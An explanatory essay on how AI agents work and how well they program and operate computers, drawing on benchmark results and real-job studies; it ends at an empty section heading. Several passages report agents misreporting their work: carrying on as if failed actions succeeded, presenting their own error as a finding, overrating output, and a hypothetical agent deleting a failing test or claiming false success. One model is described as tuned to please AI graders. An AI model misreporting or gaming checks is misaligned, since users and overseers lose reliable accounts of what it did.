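# Can AI systems learn to program and act online, and how does learning a skill differ from reading about it?

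## What the question asks and how AI agents work

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, carries out tasks by issuing commands. It may edit files and run programs in a terminal, fill in forms in a web browser, or click through the menus of a desktop application. Agents now do a lot of real programming, and companies also use them for customer service and office work.

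Much of a language model's training data is text about doing things, including software manuals, tutorials, forum threads in which programmers fix each other's bugs, and a vast amount of finished code. People who have only read about an activity usually cannot do it well, and philosophers have long distinguished knowing facts from knowing how to do something. We can therefore ask whether an AI agent can learn to program and act online (in any computer setting that responds to actions), and what an agent that has learned to do so has that a reader of the manual lacks.

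Whether AI agents can act and what that ability consists of are separate questions. Test scores and records of real jobs help answer the first. But if an agent fixed nine bugs in ten, we still wouldn't know from the score whether it had learned from manuals, from worked examples in its training text or from practice. A model might also recite a program's manual without error and still fail to operate the program. To find out what the ability consists of, researchers need to make comparisons, for instance between the same model with and without a manual, or before and after practice.

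### The model, the loop and the harness

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It has learned to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the result "a machine for continuing text". The text can be an essay, a Python program or a terminal command.

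The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a function without memory that takes a prompt and returns an answer without changing its parameters. So a model by itself can write the command that lists the files in a folder, but it can't run the command or see the list.

A loop turns the model into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model combines the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and some facts about the computer into one prompt. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a terminal command. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again.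 This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message without a tool request, which ends the turn.

The software around the model is called the harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. The harness must also keep each call within the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens per call. When a job's history exceeds a set limit, the Codex harness replaces it with a shorter version, so late in a long job the model works from what the harness has kept.

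*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that a better harness can improve an agent's results without any change to the model. An agent's test score therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains.

### One small job, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test in an invoicing program. The program has a function that turns written dates such as 03/04/2025 into calendar dates. (The job is invented, but the loop is the one just described.)

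1. The agent prints the source file. The function reads every date with the format `%m/%d/%Y`, month first.
2. It runs the failing test. The output shows that the test expected 3 April and the function returned 4 March.
3. It changes the format to `%d/%m/%Y`, day first. This is its first guess.
4. It reruns all the program's tests. The one in question now passes, but another, which used to pass, fails on the date 12/25/2024, because there is no month 25.
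5. It searches for the places that call the function. Some invoices come from an American supplier, and every call passes along a country code that the function ignores.
6. It rewrites the function so that the country code decides the order, reruns the tests, finds that they all pass, and writes a closing message to the programmer.

Much of the knowledge used here could come from a book. Python's documentation defines `%m` and `%d`, most people know that Americans write the month first, and introductions to testing advise rerunning every test after an edit. Steps 3 and 6 draw on such knowledge. But the agent learned from the output of its own commands that this function ignores a country code and that the first edit broke a second test, neither of which is in any book. The error in step 4 occurred only because the agent guessed wrong in step 3, and the next command had to address that error.

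The choice of what to do after step 4 is harder to classify. The agent could have deleted the second test, or reported success because the test it was asked about now passed. Any manual would advise against both, but an agent with that advice in its training text may still not follow it when it meets the error, or may follow it on one job and not the next.

### How a model can learn

A model could come to take those steps in several ways, which differ in what the model learns from and whether anything in it changes.

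| Route | What the model learns from | Changes the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A huge body of existing text | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on descriptions | Manuals, rules, explanations | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Working programs, logs of actions | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for its own attempts | Yes |
| In-context learning | Whatever is in its input | No |

Pretraining adjusts the parameters so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. In the notation of van Duijn and colleagues, it maximises the sum over all positions *i* of log P(u_i | u_(i−k), …, u_(i−1); Θ), where u_i is the token at position *i*, the *k* tokens before it are the context and Θ stands for the parameters. After a wrong prediction, pretraining carries on from the correct token, whereas an agent at work has to continue from its own wrong guess, which stays in the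 text. Pretraining text contains many examples of other people making and repairing mistakes, but the procedure gives the model little practice in recovering from its own.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An early case is an OpenAI model, also called Codex, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The researchers started with GPT models, which solved almost none of 164 short Python problems, and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of public Python files. The largest resulting model solved 28.8% of the problems with one try at each. The files were mostly demonstrations, in the form of finished programs, although their comments also included descriptions.

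In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model learns from its own attempts, including its errors and their consequences, so this is practice in the ordinary sense.

In-context learning does not change the model's parameters. A manual in the prompt can affect everything the agent does during a job, but the effect ends with the job unless the harness supplies the manual again. Some harnesses save notes to a file and load them next time. This can look like lasting learning, but the agent loses the notes if someone deletes the file. The same is true of what the industry calls "skills", which are documents of instructions that an agent loads while working. A skill file is a description, sometimes with scripts attached, so an agent can have the file without having the skill.

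Practice does not always change the model, either. In the date-parsing job, the agent learned from the result of its own attempt at step 4, but its parameters did not change. Whether an agent reads or practises is a separate question from whether the model changes, and experiments that mix up the two are hard to interpret.

### What counts as a skill

From here on, skill means reliably succeeding at a kind of task, including in unfamiliar cases, and recovering from one's own mistakes. Success depends on the state of the world at the end. In Anthropic's example, an agent that reports booking a flight has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

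The cases must be new because a model may otherwise reproduce a solution from its training text. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 problems by hand because the code they trained on already contained solutions to many published exercises.

Recovery belongs in the definition because so many attempts break down there. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and checked the final state of the records. Averaged over 14 models, about 80% of failures fell under tool use: the agent did not recover from an error message, an unmet precondition or a search that found nothing, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. (The labels come from visible signs in the logs, so they show where an attempt broke down better than they show why.)

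Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. When they injected faults such as time-outs into agents' tools, most models did nearly as well as without them. The data don't settle why the results differ, but one possible reason is that a time-out often goes away on a second try, while an unmet precondition calls for a change of plan. In the same experiments, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the results for many models.

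### Why one success is not enough

Because software picks tokens with some randomness, the same agent can pass a task once and fail it an hour later. Chen and colleagues show three sample problems on which their model's chance of success in a single try was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The last figure means one success in 200 tries on average, so someone who saw only a successful run would overestimate the model.

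Two measures account for this by repeating the task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed in *τ-bench*, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that it fails four tries in a row is 0.2^4, or 0.0016, so it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once. The same agent has about a 41% chance of succeeding all four times (0.8^4).

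In a real test p is unknown, so the tester runs n attempts and counts c successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. For all-k success, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k). Using c/n in place of p in the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low on average.

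The 80% example also assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent, but real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose instead that the agent always passes 80% of the tasks and never passes the rest. Its average, pass@4 and all-four success are then all 80%. An average of 80% can therefore go with all-four success anywhere from 41% to 80%. One model in *LOGIGEN* (2026) fell between these extremes, passing 81.6% of simulated retail tasks on one try and 56.1% on all four. Equal odds on every task would have given 44% on all four.

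The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time can be much wider. In tests by Li and colleagues, with 20 tries per task, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of tries and passed 47.5% of tasks every time. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B had a fairly close success rate of 51.7%, but while it solved 89% of the tasks at least once, it solved only 11% all 20 times. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), many coding agents' scores fall by a factor of two to three when they must pass all three tries instead of at least one.

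The right measure depends on the job. Where tests can pick out the good attempt, as with the date parser, failed attempts do little harm and pass@k is a fair guide. A refund sent to the wrong customer is harder to take back, so all-k success is closer to what an employer would want to know. For the study of learning, the gap between one try and many also reveals solutions that a model can produce but does not produce consistently. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds performance after training.

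An agent can get a low all-k score partly because its instructions are vague. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running GPT-5 on desktop tasks. It succeeded at least once in ten tries on about 78% of the tasks, and on all ten tries on about 36%. Removing the randomness in token choice, tested on three smaller models, helped two and hurt the third. Rewriting the instructions to spell out what the checker required did more for the GPT-5 agent, raising the share of tasks it completed on all three of three tries from 45% to 58%. Some of the earlier failures were therefore probably reasonable readings of a vague request. Even with the clearer instructions, the agent failed at least one of three tries on 42% of the tasks.

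## Test results in programming and computer use

Most of the evidence on whether agents can act comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. As of late 2026, the best agents complete around two-thirds of the tasks on several demanding benchmarks, and they outperform people on Linux desktops. On one set of tasks in iOS, the iPhone's operating system, they still fail more than half, while ordinary users complete three-quarters.

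### How testers score actions

A tester grades a quiz by comparing the model's answers with an answer key. To test whether an agent can act, the tester gives it a working computer and a goal, waits until it stops, and checks the results of its actions. A flight booking, for example, counts only if the reservation exists.

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a test of computer use, gives the scoring rule as R(τ) = g(s_T), where τ is the full record of what the agent saw and did, s_T is the machine's final state, and g is a program that inspects that state. The score depends only on the final state, so an agent that edits a budget with the mouse scores the same as one that uses keyboard shortcuts, provided the saved files match.

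In programming, g is usually a set of tests hidden from the agent. The agent receives a program's source code and a description of a fault. When the agent finishes, the tester runs the tests, some to check that the fault is gone and others to check that everything else still works. The agent can't pass by deleting a test, because the tester has a separate copy.

Some tasks, such as writing a recommendation, have no single correct end state. For these, testers write a list of yes/no criteria and have a person or another language model grade the work against it. This lets them test a much wider range of work, but the grader's mistakes affect the scores.

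### Programming

The best-known programming test is SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton released in 2023. It has 2,294 tasks from real bug reports and requests in 12 Python projects, and its hidden tests come from the changes the projects' developers made to resolve them. The best model in the first trials, Claude 2, solved about 2%. A year later OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that programmers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of these in March 2026, according to the Italian technology site Digitalic. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that models were scoring nearly 100% on this family of tests by the middle of the year.

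That last figure should be discounted somewhat, because the bug reports and fixes are public and a model may have read the answers during pretraining. The newer tests that *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes are designed to prevent this, and they are also harder in other ways. DeepSWE has 113 problems in five programming languages. They are based on real projects, but people wrote the problems and their tests specifically for DeepSWE. One problem is to extend a small language called ABS so that a programmer can take every second or third item of a list. The prompts are short, and a solution needs about 5.5 times as much code as in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier successor to SWE-bench. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%.

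Models of the same period did far worse on ProgramBench, which gives the agent a finished program that it can run, plus the documentation, and requires it to write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 targets range from entr, a small utility that runs a command whenever a file changes, to ffmpeg, which processes audio and video. No model passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. ProgramBench requires recreating a whole program rather than adding a feature to an existing one, as in DeepSWE, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

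The latest scores come from November 2026. On FrontierSWE v2, another test of programming agents, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The previous version of Fable had scored 56.3%. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. In most of the comparisons OpenAI published, its models' top scores are similar to Anthropic's, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

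Terminal-Bench covers work in a terminal more broadly, including setting up servers and repairing broken installations. The agent works in a sealed-off copy of a computer, and tests then check what it has done there. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and in early 2026 its developers reported that the best agents still scored below 65%. A newer related benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, covers scientific research. According to Hindustan Times, Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6% on it in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 64.8%.

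### Time horizons

A percentage score depends on which tasks the testers chose, so scores on different tests are hard to compare. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tries to address this by expressing ability in human working time. Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for software tasks that the model solves half the time. It does not measure how long the model works, and the model may still solve some longer tasks.

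tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, listed METR's estimates from the summer of 2025: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes.

The two GPT-5 figures are enough to estimate its chance of success on tasks of other lengths. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time t that a task takes a person. The chance of success is then 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 137 minutes and an 80% chance of success at 25 minutes, β is about 0.8. GPT-5 would therefore solve about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

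The straight line is wrong between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly changes over that range. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within the flat range, where a small change in ability changes the estimate a lot, so I would put little weight on small differences between 80% horizons of that size.

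Long horizons are hard to measure for a more practical reason. To estimate that a model has a horizon of several days, testers need enough tasks that take people that long, and some way of knowing how long people take. METR's latest update, from November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

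### Computer use

Programs and terminals consist of text, which suits a language model. Most office software was built for people who look at a screen and click, and the 2024 benchmark OSWorld tests whether agents can do the same. It has 369 tasks on real operating systems in virtual machines, and the best model in the first trials completed about 12% of them. In July 2025, a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, corrected more than 300 problems with the instructions and scoring. Digitalic reports that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on this version in March 2026, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 72.4% for people.

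The improvement over GPT-5.2 is large, but the lead over people is only about ten tasks. Digitalic also reports criticisms from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. About 10% of the tasks, some 37, rely on web data that changes over time. Many need fewer than ten steps. Around 15% can be solved from the terminal without using the graphical interface, and another 30% allow shortcuts through a Python script.

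An employer who wants a column of figures sorted will not mind that the agent wrote a script. But a score that includes tasks with such shortcuts is a weaker measure of whether the agent can operate a program that it can only see and click, which OSWorld was supposed to test.

Shen and colleagues set longer tasks on more systems. The first release of OS-Omni has 300 tasks: 48 on each of six platforms and 12 that use a desktop computer and an Android phone together. People with basic software skills who had never seen the tasks needed 67.5 steps on average, compared with 15 on OSWorld. In the main trials the agents saw only screenshots, which prevents most of the scripting shortcuts. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

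| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 78.4 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Linux | 74.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.8 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 39.6 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 18.8 |
| Android | 72.6 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Web | 76.9 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| All tasks | 76.5 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 59.7 |

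People do about equally well on every operating system tested, but Gemini 4 Argon completes nearly every task on Linux and fewer than one in five on iOS. Practice may explain the difference. Developers can run thousands of copies of Linux cheaply, whereas the macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware, so the models have probably had much less training on those systems. The scores aren't enough to confirm this, but a lack of written material seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since so much has been written about using an iPhone.

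The tasks are also short by METR's standards, as people finished them in 201 seconds on average. Yet the best agents fail a third of them, over a year after GPT-5 reached a time horizon of more than two hours on software tasks. A time horizon measured on programming evidently doesn't carry over to phones, and success with one kind of interface evidently doesn't carry over to another. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on about half of its attempts at the simulated business tasks of Li and colleagues but solved 4 of the 300 tasks here.

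Shen and colleagues sorted the common errors into four groups. Agents clicked the wrong control or misread a dense screen, lost track of information between applications, left changes unsaved, or had trouble with pop-up windows and slow loading. In a simulated bank, one agent submitted the same transfer twice. Another made five travel bookings but duplicated one and missed a required trip. The harness may have caused some of these errors, such as losing track of information, because by default it showed the model only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps.

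### Everyday tasks in ShellBench

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, tested agents on errands that people give to personal assistants. They grouped similar requests from more than 10 million that users of such assistants had agreed to share, and had developers build 100 tasks from the groups. Each task comes with a workspace containing a median of 188 files, such as emails, receipts, calendar exports and old web pages. Some files are out of date or contradict each other, and some workspaces contain phishing emails.

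In one task the agent has to choose a restaurant for four friends. A saved web page lists a bistro as open, but according to an email it is closed that evening for a private party. A Thai restaurant has a reservation available, but at the farther of its two branches. The agent also has to respect allergies, the budget and the time one guest must be back at work. It has to write a short note that recommends one place and names the files it used for the budget and timing.

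Code grades ten of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol grades the other 90 using 721 yes/no criteria in total, 340 about correctness and 381 about safety. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three identical attempts at each task. One combination of model and harness was not possible, which left 53,100 runs. Of these, 44.4% passed. Agents passed at least one of the three attempts at a task 61.2% of the time and all three 28.2% of the time. The table shows results for seven of the models, averaged over harnesses and effort levels.

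| Model | Runs passed (%) | Passed all three tries (%) | Runs failing a safety criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 48.8 | 9.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 47.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4 | 45.8 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7 | 44.8 | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 29.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1 | 7.5 | 24.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8 | 8.5 | 20.6 |

GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks, failed all three on about 25%, and passed some attempts and failed others on about a quarter. If it had the same chance of passing every task, it would have passed all three attempts on only 24% of them.

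Some failed runs still produced useful answers. In 531 attempts at the restaurant task, agents picked the right place 522 times but passed only 152 times. In 331 of the failed attempts, the only fault was that the note didn't name the files it should have. These are real failures, because the user had asked for those names, but they are much less serious than sending four people to a closed restaurant. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and about out-of-date information, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

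Across all runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion. Among runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed on safety, so an agent can do what the user asked and also do something it shouldn't have. In a task about freight charges, 40% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In another task, about a clinic appointment, the agent must use a private calendar entry to choose a time without revealing that entry in its reply.

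However, among the tasks chosen for public release, the criterion that agents failed most often required a plan to collect a child from school. Agents failed it in 79.5% of runs, and an answer that didn't mention the child counted as a failure. Koc and colleagues judge that six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that group work this way, so the figure partly measures incomplete answers. The judge may also be too strict. Human graders agreed with it on 90% of a sample of its decisions, but confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures in that sample. I therefore treat 15.7% as the share of runs that broke a written requirement, and expect the share that would have harmed someone to be lower.

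The choice of harness made little difference on average. The five harnesses' mean scores ranged from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw. Several of the authors help to maintain OpenClaw, but it beat the next harness, Pi, by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores between combinations of model and harness, and the harness for 0.36%, with the rest due to particular pairings and chance. The model's share is so high partly because the models range from very weak to very strong. Among the five best models, the harness accounted for 16.5% of the variation.

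The harness can greatly affect a particular model's score. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of runs in Pi but only 38.1% in Claude Code, where nearly a fifth of its runs left no files. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. A ranking of models in one harness could easily be different in another.

### Leaks, graders and tidy goals

Test designers have several ways to keep answers out of training data. Koc and colleagues are releasing only 20 of their 100 tasks, and Shen and colleagues plan to publish new and harder sets as the old ones become less useful. Other tests use material that few people have written about, such as the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and the obscure programming languages in EsoLang-Bench. These methods don't remove the advantage of having trained on similar tasks. A model that has trained on thousands of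 bug fixes will find a new one easier even if it has never seen that particular bug. That isn't cheating, but a high score on new tasks of a familiar type doesn't show how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar type.

Graders can also be unreliable. ShellBench used GPT-6.1 Sol as its judge, although that model was also being tested. In a separate check, GPT-6.1 Sol repeatedly graded 40 unchanged pieces of work and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail. thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If so, tests with AI judges will overstate such models' abilities more than tests that inspect files or run code.

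Models with high average scores can also be unreliable on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The weakest of the 18 fell much further. Problems with seeing accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

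Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use. The models also answered in a single turn, without tools, so the test doesn't measure how well they can act.

The result still matters for agents, because small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can never repair a mistake. Over 67 steps, about as many as a person takes on an OS-Omni task, its chance of finishing is 0.99^67, or 51%. Real agents do better when they notice their errors and worse when one error leads to others. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports results on 676 tasks in MacAgentBench, a test on Apple computers. The best set-up succeeded at least once in four tries on 85.2% of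 tasks, but all four times on only 58.6%.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and that this applies to METR's tests too. I think he is right about the direction of the bias. Benchmark designers who need a program to decide between pass and fail will tend to leave out jobs where the client changes their mind, where half the work is finding out what the client wants, or where the result is only good if a colleague can maintain it next year. ShellBench is somewhat closer to such jobs because it includes contradictory files, but its requests are still complete, with a median length of 43 words. The Remote Labor Index is closer still, because it gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for.

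## Results on real jobs

Agents do worse on real jobs than on most benchmarks, but some results have improved very fast. On one set of freelance projects, the best agent matched a paid professional 2.5% of the time in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. Other studies look at work in a research group, at an AI company and on open-source software.

### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a test from jobs freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 people on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and bought samples of their past projects. After filtering these and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, including architectural drawings, product designs, animations, sound effects, games and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The largest took over 100 hours and cost more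 than $10,000.

The agent gets the brief and the input files, such as a sketch of a floor plan. Graders compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with a checklist for each project, but work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. For example, a client who orders a logo doesn't specify that it mustn't look like a child's drawing. Hidden tests and yes/no criteria miss such unstated requirements unless the test's designers anticipate them.

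Three people grade each piece of work, and the majority decides. The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the grading is reliable, because almost all the work fails. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. The team also audited all the work that the graders had passed, which is more reassuring.

In the first trials, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). These were mostly cheap projects, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Mazeika and colleagues note that another study from about the same time found models close to human level on narrower office tasks such as writing and web search.

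Many of the failures were basic. Evaluators found work of poor quality in 45.6% of about 400 evaluations, incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. Some work had several faults. One common fault was a video far shorter than the client had asked for, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when this meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game.

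The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from 2026. Anthropic published the latest scores in its November launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Agent or model | Automation rate (%) | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Manus | 2.5 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | Center for AI Safety |
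| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | Anthropic |

Claude Fable 5 at first scored 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Graders had results for only 218 of the projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Even if the model had failed all the others, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

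The test setup improved along with the models. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety provided a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor where the job needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. This helped because agents tend to overrate their own work. The published scores don't separate the effect of these changes from that of better models.

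The 41.3% figure also comes from the company that sells the model. But it is about twice the score the company reports for its own Claude Opus 5.5, and an error would have to be very large to explain the whole increase from 2.5% a year earlier.

People still have to grade the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files in real applications, and adjusted it until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human graders' 3.3%. But it was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

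In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A judge would miss this without opening and inspecting the 3D file, which requires the same ability to operate software that the agent lacked.

The freelance results also don't fit the assumption behind time horizons that longer tasks are harder. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long the professional had needed, success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. The agents couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which can be quick for a professional, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Job length may be a fair guide to difficulty within programming, but it is a poor guide across different kinds of work.

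The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. It also leaves out back-end development (programming the parts of a website that users don't see), because graders can't easily judge it on a web page. An employer could therefore learn little from a high score about how an agent would do at ordinary software work, or whether it can find out what a client wants.

### Work at a research group

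Epoch AI, the research group that criticised OSWorld, has tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises a round of these tests from October. Graders marked each result against the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average.

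The Remote Labor Index counts a project only if all of it is acceptable, so this score isn't comparable with an automation rate of 65%. At Epoch, no result was acceptable as a whole. Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or revised every one if a person had submitted it. They also warn that agents may be earning the easier points. For instance, proposing a promising research direction is easier than designing an experiment that someone can carry out.

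In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It didn't recognise its mistake and presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a designer at Epoch drew a simple one.

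*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with six models. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. The two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so models with similar combined scores can evidently differ by 17 points on real work.

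Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which resembles the freelance agents' overoptimism.

Epoch's standard is demanding, since managers often send back an employee's first draft too, with comments and another try. The average also leaves out some of the agents' successes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the group keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered, its scores will rise more slowly than the agents' usefulness.

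In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based mainly at Princeton gave agents a much longer research job. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have read the answers during training or found them online.

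The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, never changed course fundamentally, and finished with more than half the budget for model use unspent. They also ignored explicit limits on paper length.

Automated reviews during the work pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Unlike the agent in the failed pilot experiment at Epoch, which misunderstood what had gone wrong, these agents had a largely correct description of the problem and still didn't solve it.

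Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But they had spent months on the same problem, so they could spot weaknesses that a general checklist wouldn't cover.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

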